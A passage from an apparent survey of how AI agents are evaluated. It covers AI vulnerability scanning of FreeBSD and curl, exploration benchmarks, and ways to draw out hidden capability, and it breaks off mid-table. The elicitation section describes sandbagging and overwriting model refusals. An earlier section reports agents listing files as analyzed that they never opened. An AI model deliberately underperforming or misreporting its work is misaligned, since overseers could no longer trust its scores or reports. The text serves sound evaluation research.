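Fort first tested it on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair, with three runs per model on each version.

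| Model | Flaw detected before the repair | Same flaw not reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file, compared with 12 in the earlier test. Part of the improvement comes from the change of models. The three models that were in both tests judged the repaired code correctly in eight of nine runs, up from five, but detected the flaw in six of nine, down from nine. Some loss of sensitivity was to be expected, since the models were reading a whole file of 1,653 lines this time.

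The two scores for repaired code also measure different things. In the first test, a model had to judge the function safe, while in the second it only had to avoid reporting this one flaw. A run that reported five nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file would still have counted as a success. The new score shows that the models usually noticed the repair, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms the scanner produces.

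Fort chose a file he already knew was important. He argues that this makes no difference, because the scanner handles each file separately and would give the same result for any folder containing it. He is probably right that the scanner would still detect the flaw, but people might not notice the finding among reports from thousands of other files in a full scan.

The prompts also contained expert knowledge, including worked examples of common memory errors in C and C++, the type of error in the FreeBSD file. Using such prompts in a commercial product is legitimate, because an expert can write them without knowing where any particular flaw is. They make it harder to credit the result to the small models alone. But Fort's claim is about the whole system, so this objection matters less for his argument than for how others have used the result.

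AISLE's commercial system had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The nano-analyzer scanner reliably detected only a handful of those Fort tried, and he presented detailed results for the one it detected most reliably. On that flaw, the six models succeeded in 11 of 18 runs. Fort expects this approach to miss most of AISLE's more complex findings. His published benchmark doesn't include the harder of Anthropic's two flaws, the one in OpenBSD.

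Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had survived the automatic review. He ranked them by the scanner's confidence, examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants, and reported several to FreeBSD. He doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real.

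Fort lists two bugs in the network file system as confirmed, although by his account the maintainer had confirmed only the first, a missing fix that another tool had prompted in 2017. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing the second, a memory error that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. This is the best evidence in AISLE's reply, because nobody had told the model where to look. The project's model use, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in total, excluding the time people spent on review.

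The kernel scan doesn't show that the scanner would have brought the original FreeBSD flaw to anyone's attention. Suppose that 400 findings survived and Fort read 40. If the confidence ranking were no better than chance, he would have read any given finding 10% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano detected the flaw in two runs out of three, so the overall probability would be

**1 × 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%**

With a perfect ranking, it would be 67%. Fort doesn't report where the known flaw would have ranked, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

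### Two local models and 50 files

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent repetition that came closer to a real search. The blogger ran AISLE's scanner on FreeBSD's whole remote procedure call subsystem, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, which included the flawed file. The two models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B, were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

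Neither run's final results included the flaw. Gemma described a length check that didn't exist, so the scanner dropped the finding before the review stage. GPT-OSS-20b reported the flaw, but only one of its three review rounds rated it valid and the other two were uncertain, so the scanner dropped it too.

The models did better when the runs were repeated. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 further reviews. The first two runs alone would have suggested that the models couldn't do the task, and someone who saw only Gemma's repeat scans might have thought it never failed. Because the repeats covered only the known file or the known finding, they don't give a success rate for the whole search.

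False alarms were harder to eliminate. The first run left 30 findings after review, and clearbluejar checked all of them against the source code. Only one was a real defect, an unrelated error that could make the program freeze. The second run left 21 findings, with much the same result. At Gemma's rate of 30 findings for every 50 files, the kernel's full 35,000 files would yield 21,000. The actual number could be much lower, because code that handles network requests probably produces more findings than most, and Fort's scan with a different model left only hundreds. The amount of review needed can therefore depend heavily on the model and the code.

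clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four. The summary of the post gives the impression that the FreeBSD flaw was among the survivors, but it had never been among Gemma's 30. The blogger fed it to the new stage separately, and the stage kept it five times out of five. The five findings left from the original 30 still seem to have been false alarms, which suggests that the stage also discarded the one real defect.

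The reduction in false alarms came without any change to the model, which is good support for AISLE's view that changes to the system can make a small model much more useful. But the blogger designed the new stage after seeing the false alarms it had to remove, so it may do less well on other code. Designing it also took someone with the expertise to recognize why the findings were wrong.

### Six to zero on curl

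AISLE's later results on curl have the advantage that curl's maintainers decided which findings were real. The maintainers had rejected four of Mythos's five reports in May 2026. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), three of these concerned behaviour that curl already documented, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. By then, AISLE's system and other AI tools had already searched the code.

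AISLE then searched the code again. According to SecurityWeek, curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities found in a wider effort that followed the Mythos scan. AISLE (2026) claims to have found six of them, including the oldest flaw anyone had reported in curl.

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes the comparison that AISLE has publicized most. It reports that on 24 August Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system and submitted 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE filed its reports, so AISLE couldn't have chosen the comparison after seeing its own results.

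Some of the difference could come from the order of the searches. A tool that has already searched a program and had its findings fixed should find less the second time, however good it is. But AISLE had also searched curl repeatedly, so this can't explain the whole difference.

The result supports the claim that a specialized system can find flaws that a leading laboratory's tool misses, which is part of AISLE's argument, but it can't show that small models are enough. Fort says AISLE's commercial system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and neither side has published the models, prompts and budgets behind the August searches. The two products may differ in all of these, so the comparison leaves open how much the model contributed.

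The score of six to zero also reflected only one point in time, and the empty lists in August were a poor guide to how many flaws were left. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, wrote that the maintainers still had a long queue of reports, mostly from AISLE, and knew that some were real. Stenberg (2026) later reported, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, that 22 vulnerabilities were awaiting the October release, one of them rated high.

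In November, Anthropic's new scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11%, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and the last would have introduced the weakness it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that the service labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The project had also raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so this rate isn't directly comparable with AISLE's six out of 29, many of which were still under review when Fort wrote.

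### The comparison that would settle it

To measure how much being given the location helped, evaluators would have to run the same models in the same scaffold with and without it. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code scanners, came closest. Semgrep gave five models either the whole file or only the flawed function, with eight runs for each flaw in each condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the model named the right function as its main finding and described the flaw at least broadly.

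| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

DeepSeek's results call for some caution. It described the OpenBSD flaw but concluded at least once that the code was safe. For FreeBSD, Semgrep's summary lists no successes for DeepSeek, while the run-by-run results show up to four.

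Across the five models, showing the function raised the number of successes on the OpenBSD flaw from 1 in 40 runs to 32 in 40, a guidance effect of about 78 percentage points. On the FreeBSD flaw, the effect was between 73 and 83 points, depending on how DeepSeek is counted. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name a different one as its main finding. If runs on the whole file also count when they mention the right function as a secondary finding, the effect falls to between 53 and 63 points. No run in either condition met Semgrep's strictest standard for the FreeBSD flaw, which required the exact size limit behind the overflow.

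A better scaffold can replace much of this hint. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test in which the agent was given the right file but had to split it up itself. The agent split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, one of which was the flawed function, and a separate agent then examined each piece. Claude Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs, although it had never given the right main finding when Semgrep showed it the whole file. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw, so with this scaffold the result on the harder flaw still depended on the model.

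Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, doesn't report how many false findings came from the other pieces. Scanning a file cost up to $30, so scanning 35,000 files could cost about $1 million. An evaluator using this scaffold on a whole kernel would probably first need a way to choose which files to scan.

None of these tests ran Mythos Preview and AISLE's small models in the same scaffold. A decisive experiment would do that with the same budget, on a few dozen flaws disclosed after the models' training data ends. Each model would attempt each flaw with the function named and with only the whole project, and evaluators would use both the flawed and the repaired versions and count every false report. The quantity of interest would be

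**extra dependence on the hint = guidance effect for the small model − guidance effect for the large model**

The flaws would have to be hard enough that the large model sometimes missed them even when shown the function. Otherwise, its score wouldn't show much about its ability to recognize flaws. If the small models did about as well as the large one when shown the function but much worse when they weren't, the large model's advantage would be in searching for the flawed code, and AISLE's first study would have left out the most important part. If they did about as well in both conditions, with no more false reports for each real one, AISLE would be right that a good system can make up for a weaker model.

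## Measuring how well agents explore

An agent that misses a flaw may never have opened the right file, or it may have read the faulty code and seen nothing wrong with it. Scoring only the final result doesn't distinguish these failures. Evaluators can also score the search itself, either by asking the agent where the flaw is or by recording what it looked at.

### Naming the right files

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, tested whether agents could locate 500 known flaws from 290 open-source repositories. The agent gets the whole repository from just before the fix and a general description of a class of weakness, such as letting outsiders use up a server's memory. This is more information than agents get at Level 0 of *CyberGym* but less than at Level 1. The agent can list, search and read files with up to 15 terminal commands, but it can't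 change or run anything. It then names the files it thinks contain the flaw or reports that there is none. The correct answer is the files the developers changed in the fix, excluding tests and documentation.

The score combines precision, the share of the named files that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct files that the agent named:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

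If the fix changed three files (the median) and the agent names two files, one of them correct, the agent's precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3, and its F1 score is 0.4. An agent that named ten files, including all three correct ones, would score 0.46, even though a reviewer would have to read seven irrelevant files. An agent that names no correct file scores 0. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all 500 tasks.

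The agents also attempt each task on the repaired repository, where they should name no file. The table shows both results for some of the 27 models and for Semgrep's rule-based scanner.

| System | File F1 | Repaired repositories with no file named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.229 | 27.9% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 | 19.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
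| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 32.9% |
| Semgrep scanner | 0.086 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 86.8% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 100.0% |

Even the best scores are low. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right files in only 10% of tasks, and in 38.4% of tasks no model named a single correct file. The tight budget is probably part of the reason. Codex averaged 286 model calls per task on *CyberBinGym*, while these agents were limited to 15 commands, and in 32% of the imperfect runs they used nearly all 15 without giving an answer. The scores therefore measure quick searches by models that now have stronger successors. Scores were also much lower for large repositories, averaging 0.058 for those over 10 MB and 0.598 for those under 100 KB, though the second figure is based on only 20 tasks.

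Antares-3B has only 3 billion parameters, but it did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 because Cisco trained it for this job. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026), in *Antares*, started from one of IBM's small Granite models, which scored 0.000 on the benchmark. They trained it on examples of security reasoning and terminal searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right files. The result shows that developers can train a very small model to search code well, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could prove or exploit what it finds. The comparison with a general-purpose model also favours Antares-3B, because largely the same team built the model and the benchmark, and the training used the same kind of task and tools as the benchmark.

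The results on repaired repositories make Antares-3B look much less useful. It named files in about 98% of the flawed repositories and 97% of the repaired ones, so a report from it is almost no evidence that the flaw is present. GLM-5.2 had a lower F1 score but was better at telling the two apart, naming files in about 71% of the flawed repositories and 42% of the repaired ones.

An agent that suspects the wrong files has no reason to change its answer when the developers repair a different one. But this can't fully explain why Antares-3B almost always named a file even after the repair, since it had named at least one correct file in about 37% of the flawed repositories. It may have learned in training that naming some file is nearly always rewarded.

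A repaired repository may still contain other flaws of the same class, so some of these false alarms could be real findings. The scoring also counts an agent as correct on a repaired repository if it runs out of commands, refuses the task or gives no answer. Specificity is therefore informative only alongside a measure of what the agent finds. Granite-4.0-1B, for example, has perfect specificity but found nothing in the flawed repositories.

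### Handing over the correct files

A localization score shows how often an agent finds the right files, but not how much better it would do if it didn't have to look for them. Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*. They had Claude search for 108 known flaws in 19 C and C++ projects. They had prepared two guides from studies of other flaws, one on where flaws tend to occur and one on which code patterns to suspect.

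In the main experiment, the agent searched the whole project with either both guides or neither. In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent the files that the fix had changed, without naming the faulty function or the type of flaw, and compared its results with and without the pattern guide. The table shows how many of the 108 flaws led the agent to report something in the right function, and how many had their cause, as fixed by the developers, correctly described. The second number is the average of three language models' verdicts.

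| What the agent got | Right function | Right cause |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project, no guide | 22 | 12 |
| Whole project, both guides | 35 | 13 |
| Correct files, no guide | 80 | 48 |
| Correct files, pattern guide | 83 | 49 |

Giving the agent the files raised the rate at which it identified the right function by 54 percentage points and the right cause by 34. Kawakoya and colleagues ran the two experiments separately and each condition only once per version of the code, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large. This agent mainly lacked the location of the flaws. It also had trouble recognizing them, since it failed to identify the right cause for more than half even when it had the files. The pattern guide, meant to help with recognition, made almost no difference overall.

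The experiment also shows that dividing an agent's unaided success rate by its guided one can underestimate how often it reaches the right place. The agent found the right function for 22 of the 108 flaws unaided and for 80 (74%) when it was given the files, which yields an estimate of 28%. But the unaided agent reported something in the right file for 57 flaws (53%). The estimate was too low because the agent often reached the right file and then reported the wrong function. It found the right function for only 22 of those 57 flaws (39%).

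The likely reason is that agents searching a whole project had to divide their attention, typically among 12 to 17 files, while agents given the right files could read them closely. Telling an agent where to look therefore also helps it recognize the flaw, so evaluators can't treat the probabilities of reaching the code and recognizing the flaw as independent.

An agent given the right file can still have a lot of code to search, whereas AISLE gave its models isolated functions. In files of more than 5,000 lines, the pattern guide raised the number of right functions found from 11 to 15 out of 21. In files under 500 lines, it lowered the number from 14 to 11 out of 17. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are consistent with guidance helping most when there is the most code to search.

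When the agent had to search the whole project, the pattern guide seems to have made it stop too soon, even though the agent was instructed never to stop until it had found every vulnerability. The agent's report had slots for 13 patterns, and it tended to finish once it had something to write for those that seemed relevant. In one project, it read a file only as far as line 7,999, but the flawed function began at line 9,287.

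The guide to locations was more successful. It ranks functions by structural clues, such as a loop that reads through a buffer without checking where the buffer ends, and needs no language model. On average, the top 22% of functions in its ranking included 63% of those that the developers later repaired. In a separate comparison, an agent reported something in the right file for 82 of 108 flaws with the guide, compared with 69 without it. An evaluator can give this kind of hint without knowing where any flaw is.

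Evaluators should measure an agent's search from its record of commands rather than from its report. In these experiments, 10 of 47 reports by agents with both guides listed files or groups of files as analyzed although the agent had never opened or searched them.

### Exploring before there is a task

Evaluators can also score exploration when there is nothing in particular to find. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three text-only simulated worlds, covering household chores, science experiments and crafting. The agents had no task other than to learn as much as they could in up to 100 steps. The instruction to explore still gave them a goal, so this test differs from those that let an agent do whatever it likes.

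The measure is a simple fraction:

**checkpoint coverage = checkpoints discovered ÷ all checkpoints**

A checkpoint is a place, an object or a possible action, such as opening a particular drawer. A program lists the checkpoints using the simulator's internal state, then ticks off each one when the agent's actions and the simulator's replies show that the agent has discovered it. Neither step requires a human or a language model to judge.

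To test whether the exploration was useful, Ye and colleagues had each explorer write notes on what it had learned. They gave the notes to a second agent, which always ran the small model Qwen3-4B, and compared its task success rate with and without them. The table gives averages over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Checkpoint coverage | Change in the second agent's success (points) |
|---|---|---|
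| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Notes from the two explorers with the widest coverage helped the second agent, while notes from the others made it do slightly worse. A patchy account of a world can mislead an agent that relies on it. But coverage may not be the only reason Claude's notes were better. A stronger model probably also writes clearer notes and adds sensible advice from general knowledge. One way to check this would be to have Claude write advice without exploring, which Ye and colleagues don't report doing.

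Training the two Qwen models to complete tasks made them explore less of their surroundings. In one simulated bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once and declared that it was done. The number of steps can be a misleading measure of exploration. In the household world, the task-trained Qwen3-4B took more steps than the original model (36 against 19) but discovered slightly less (33% against 36%).

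Ye and colleagues then trained agents on both tasks and exploration, using checkpoint coverage as the reward in one of every six practice runs. In the same bedroom, an agent trained this way explored for 49 steps and covered 87% of the checkpoints. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks was 77.2% with this training, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. When the agents explored before starting the task, the success rate rose to 79.5% with the mixed training but fell slightly to 73.5% with task-only training.

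Some of this improvement may have little to do with knowing the surroundings. Agents with exploration training also got stuck less often, with repeated actions making up 25% of all actions in failed runs, down from 63%. The training may simply have taught them to give up sooner on actions that don't work. Exploring first also gives an agent extra steps in the same world, so the rise from 77.2% to 79.5% comes from comparing runs with unequal numbers of steps.

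### Learning rules that contradict the manual

In a household world, an agent can rely heavily on what it already knows about kitchens. *ExplorationBench* (2026) removes this advantage with two invented worlds, a small programming language with 31 altered rules and a system of formal logic with 24. These rules contradict both common knowledge and the manual that comes with the worlds. For example, the programming language silently changes whole numbers, so a command to print 100 prints 127.

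Each system starts with the false manual and a few worked examples. It then has four rounds to try its own programs or proofs and see the results. At the end of each round, the evaluators copy the conversation, switch off the tools in the copy and ask the system to solve 70 new problems. An interpreter or a proof checker marks the answers. The evaluators then discard the copy so that the system learns nothing from the test.

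The benchmark compares this self-directed exploration with several other conditions. In one, the system answers directly. In another, it gets the same number of turns but no feedback from the world. In two more, it gets feedback on experiments it doesn't choose at the time, either a replay of those from its own best run or a fixed series that is the same for every system. Finally, the evaluators give the system the complete set of true rules, either before or after it explores.

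| Difference between conditions | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Turns without feedback, minus direct answers | Extra thinking |
| Self-directed exploration, minus turns without feedback | Evidence from the world |
| Self-directed exploration, minus replayed experiments | Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results |
| Replayed experiments, minus the fixed series | The quality of the system's own experiments |
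| Rules supplied at the start, minus self-directed exploration | The cost of having to discover the rules |
| Rules supplied after exploring, minus rules supplied at the start | Practice in using the rules |

Feedback from the environment made by far the largest difference. In the programming language, the best exploring system solved 89.0% of the problems, while systems with the same number of turns but no feedback solved between 0.5% and 11.0%. When the facts are arbitrary and the manual is wrong, a system can't learn them just by thinking more.

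The table shows results in the programming language for three of the ten systems. Each explored three times, but the evaluators ran each of the other conditions only once per system.

| System | Before exploring | After exploring, best run | After exploring, mean | Rules at the start | Rules after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 91.9% |
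| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4% | 79.0% | 39.7% | 79.5% | 88.1% |

*ExplorationBench* ranks systems by their best run, which makes exploration look better relative to the other conditions. By that measure, Claude Opus 5 scored higher after exploring (89.0%) than when it was told the rules (85.2%). But its average after exploring was 73.5%, so it typically did worse after exploring than when told the rules.

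GPT-5.6 Sol provides stronger evidence that exploration helps. Its lowest score when exploring was 73.8%, above the 69.5% it scored when given the rules at the start. Experimenting may have given it practice that a list of rules couldn't. In the logic system, by contrast, agents given the rules scored between 96% and 100%, more than any of them reached by exploring, so discovering the rules was the main difficulty there.

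The same problem affects the comparison with replayed experiments. Nine of the ten systems did worse in the programming language when they were given the experiments from their own best run than when they chose experiments as they went. Systems may learn more from an experiment when it answers a question they have just thought of. But the best of three runs probably also involved some luck in interpreting the results, which a single replay wouldn't reproduce, so scores would probably have dropped even if choosing the experiments made no difference.

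Scores clearly depend a great deal on luck. With the same budget, the system Kimi K3 ended one exploration of the programming language at 79.0% and another at 5.7%. Exploring for longer didn't always help, since 6 of the 30 runs in that world finished at least 3 points below an earlier score. A single exploratory run is therefore poor evidence of what a system can do. Skill in one world also doesn't seem to carry over reliably to another, as the systems' rankings in the two worlds were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.35).

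The evaluators also asked each system to state the rules it believed it had found, which separates discovering a rule from using it. When a system had correctly stated every rule a problem needed, it still solved the problem only 73.4% of the time. Accuracy also measures discovery unevenly. Two rules that shift a count or position by one affect 51 of the 70 programming problems, so a system that missed only those two could still score very badly.

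### Does looking first cause success?

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between exploration and success in more ordinary work. They gave 13 models 84 tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for building games, with 16 attempts at each task. One task was to make every light in a school start switched on. The prompt didn't mention that the lights were in eight separate folders, each with a setting that controlled its lights. The models' success rates on this task ranged from 0% to 100%.

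The agents had five tools for inspecting and three for making changes, so the researchers could tell the two kinds of action apart in the record. For each task, they also listed the objects and scripts that a correct solution has to deal with. They compared runs by the same model on the same task. On tasks that involved changing only the scene, runs in which the agent inspected every listed item before acting on it succeeded 13.4 percentage points more often than runs in which it inspected none of them (95% interval 1.2 to 25.7). On tasks that involved only writing scripts, the difference was 9.8 points (3.6 to 16.0).

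The number of observations an agent makes is a much poorer guide to success. GPT-5.4 made 10.3 observations per run and solved 40.0% of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5 made 3.9 and solved 51.7%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between observations and success is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. Priyanshu and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.72 between commands used and localization scores, but weak models in their test often gave up early, so the number of commands may largely reflect which models could keep working at all.

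Comparing runs by the same model on the same task controls for the model's general ability and the task's difficulty, but it doesn't prove that looking first causes success. In some runs, the model may happen to interpret the request more accurately from the start. It would then be more likely both to inspect the right objects and to make the right change, even if the inspection contributed nothing. If the association were entirely causal, an effect of 10 to 13 points would still leave many failures unexplained, since the best model failed in nearly half of its attempts.

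Evidence for a causal effect is stronger when evaluators change only what the agent can learn. When *ExplorationBench* removed feedback, nearly all of the success disappeared. Ye and colleagues varied the number of exploration steps while keeping the agent that used the notes the same. Notes from only 10 steps made that agent do worse, while notes from longer exploration by the agent trained to explore helped it. These results come from worlds designed to contain facts that the agent can't guess. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary software, where a model can often guess correctly how a program is organized.

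Finding the right information also helps little if the agent can't use it. On Wikipedia tasks, hints led web agents to the right evidence, but their decisions were no better on average. The agent in *The Agent's First Day* still failed after a hint had named the right method.

Turkel and colleagues could test for a causal effect by adding the contents of the necessary objects to the prompt in a random half of the runs. If success rose by about 10 points, lack of information would explain most of the association they found. If success barely changed, inspecting the right objects would mainly be a sign that the agent already understood the task.

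## Drawing out capability that a first test misses

An agent can fail a test of something it is able to do. The scaffold may be too weak, the budget may be too small, or the model may refuse or underperform on purpose. Evaluators need to know which happened, because a fix for one usually doesn't help with the others.

If the scaffold is too weak or the budget too small, evaluators can supply better tools, allow more steps or reasoning, or run the agent again. A hint will often reveal the missed ability too, because it spares the agent some of the work that used up its budget, but it won't help an agent whose tools keep failing.

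Refusals are usually easy to spot in the logs. Evaluators can test the model with its safeguards switched off, or overwrite each refusal, as Kinniment and colleagues did in 2023. A hint doesn't remove the cause of a refusal, and a detailed description of a flaw could make one more likely.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is much harder to see, because the model may give the same kind of wrong answer as a weaker model trying its best. Researchers have tried remedies such as retraining the model and disturbing its internal workings. A hint is unlikely to reveal sandbagging, since the model can deliberately fail with the hint too. If an agent knows the exact location of a flaw but still fails at a step it manages easily elsewhere, evaluators have some reason to suspect sandbagging, but agents also perform inconsistently when they aren't holding back.

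### When a guided score is an upper bound

Giving an agent a hint is one way to draw out capability. If an agent is told which function is faulty and then writes a working proof of concept, it can do the later steps, but the result doesn't show that it would have found the function without the hint. In the experiment by Kawakoya and colleagues, Claude found far fewer of the faulty functions when nobody gave it the right files.

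Apart from chance, the guided score is an upper bound on what the agent could do alone, as long as the hint is accurate and doesn't distract the agent, both kinds of run have the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts, and the same results count as success.

Published tests often break one of these conditions. The descriptions in *CVE-Bench* may have distracted AutoGPT from easier flaws, and *Cybench* gave guided and unguided agents different action budgets. In *SciResearch-Eval*, extra reasoning helped Claude Opus 5.5 far more than a strategy hint did, so its guided score at low effort was far below the most it could score unaided.

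An unaided success is easier to interpret. If it is genuine, it sets a lower bound on the model's ability, however poor the scaffold was, because the model has done the task once.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to draw out more capability is to let the agent try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts

**P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

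Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 *CyberBinGym* tasks and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. To estimate the success rate for two attempts, they averaged over every possible pair of runs. The table compares their results with what the formula predicts from the single-run rate.

| Attempts | Crash input, predicted | Crash input, measured | Exploit, predicted | Exploit, measured | Average cost per task |
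|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 68.3% | – | 11.7% | $36 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% | $71 |
| 3 | 96.8% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 25.0% | $107 |

The measured rates rise more slowly than predicted because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its single-run rate is 50%, and it stays at 50% however often the agent tries, but the formula predicts 75% after two attempts. To get the right answer, an evaluator has to apply the formula to each task separately and then take the average:

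**success rate over k attempts = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]**

where *pᵢ* is the chance of success on task *i*. This average is always at or below the figure that the simple formula gives.

The measured rates imply that Codex produced a valid crash input in all three runs on nine tasks, in two runs on five, in one run on four, and in none on two. If every task had the same 68.3% chance of success in each run, the expected numbers would be about six, nine, four and one. Codex therefore had more tasks than expected that it always solved and more that it never solved. But the sample is small. Even if all the tasks were equally hard, two or more would go unsolved about 13% of the time, so the two unsolved tasks could be partly due to luck.

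Exploits were much less reliable. Codex exploited two tasks in two of its three runs and three tasks in only one, and it exploited none in all three. A single run would have revealed two or three of these five tasks on average. Running each task three times instead of once raised the cost per exploited task from about $305 to about $426.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds makes sense only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can, by seeing whether the break-in worked. The same measure can exaggerate an agent's usefulness in research, where a person might have to choose between three conflicting answers without knowing which is right.

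### What failure rules out

Suppose that an agent fails in all of 10 independent runs on a task. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, an evaluator can ask which value of *p* would produce 10 failures in a row only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26**

At 95% confidence, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 10 runs.

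For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so it falls to about 3% after 100 straight failures and about 1% after 300. Kimi exploited none of the 100 *CyberBinGym* tasks in the main test, so its average exploit rate on such tasks could still have been close to 3%. It did complete one exploit when given descriptions of the flaws.

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If an agent fails 10 times because the sandbox lacks a library it needs, the last nine runs add almost no information. The limit also applies only to the agent as the evaluators set it up. If the model refused every time or was sandbagging, evaluators would learn nothing about what it could do, even from 300 failures.

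### The effect of the scaffold

Evaluators have long tried to improve an agent before scoring it. METR's 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o is an early example. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that in METR's later work on the length of tasks that models can complete, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. METR treats the resulting scores as reasonable lower bounds. Unequal tuning matters more when comparing models, because a model that gets more tuning may look stronger relative to the others than it really is.

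The gains from elicitation can be large. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues, which reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a great deal on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real projects.

Starace ran a more controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. He tested five models in three scaffolds, with up to three attempts at each of 139 questions. In the first scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting in a simple loop. The second divides planning, acting and reviewing progress among three roles. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it gets any tools.

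Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. This main result excludes runs that a software fault broke, and the difference is 14 points if those runs count as failures. Neither figure is clearly right. Counting broken runs as failures lowers a scaffold's score because of an unrelated fault, but excluding them could inflate its score if the fault tended to occur on harder questions.

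The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser, while they had web search and a text editor. Opus did worst in the simple loop on the harder questions, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on the easier questions are better evidence that the scaffold itself matters, because they differed clearly between the two scaffolds with the same tools.

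GPT-5.5 appeared much less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Starace measured the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, which for GPT-5.5 was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Even these gaps may be overstated, because a gap measured this way can't be negative, so chance alone would produce one between three equally good scaffolds.

Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions when broken runs were left out. Before the experiment, Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models, which would have let evaluators worry less about scaffolds as models improve. Reasoning was switched off for every model, which may have increased the effect, since a scaffold that forces a model to plan could replace some of the thinking it would otherwise do.

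### Reasoning effort and safeguards

Wijayadi and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning directly, by running Codex on 20 tasks with no reasoning and with the maximum.

| Reasoning | Valid crash inputs | Exploits | Average cost per task |
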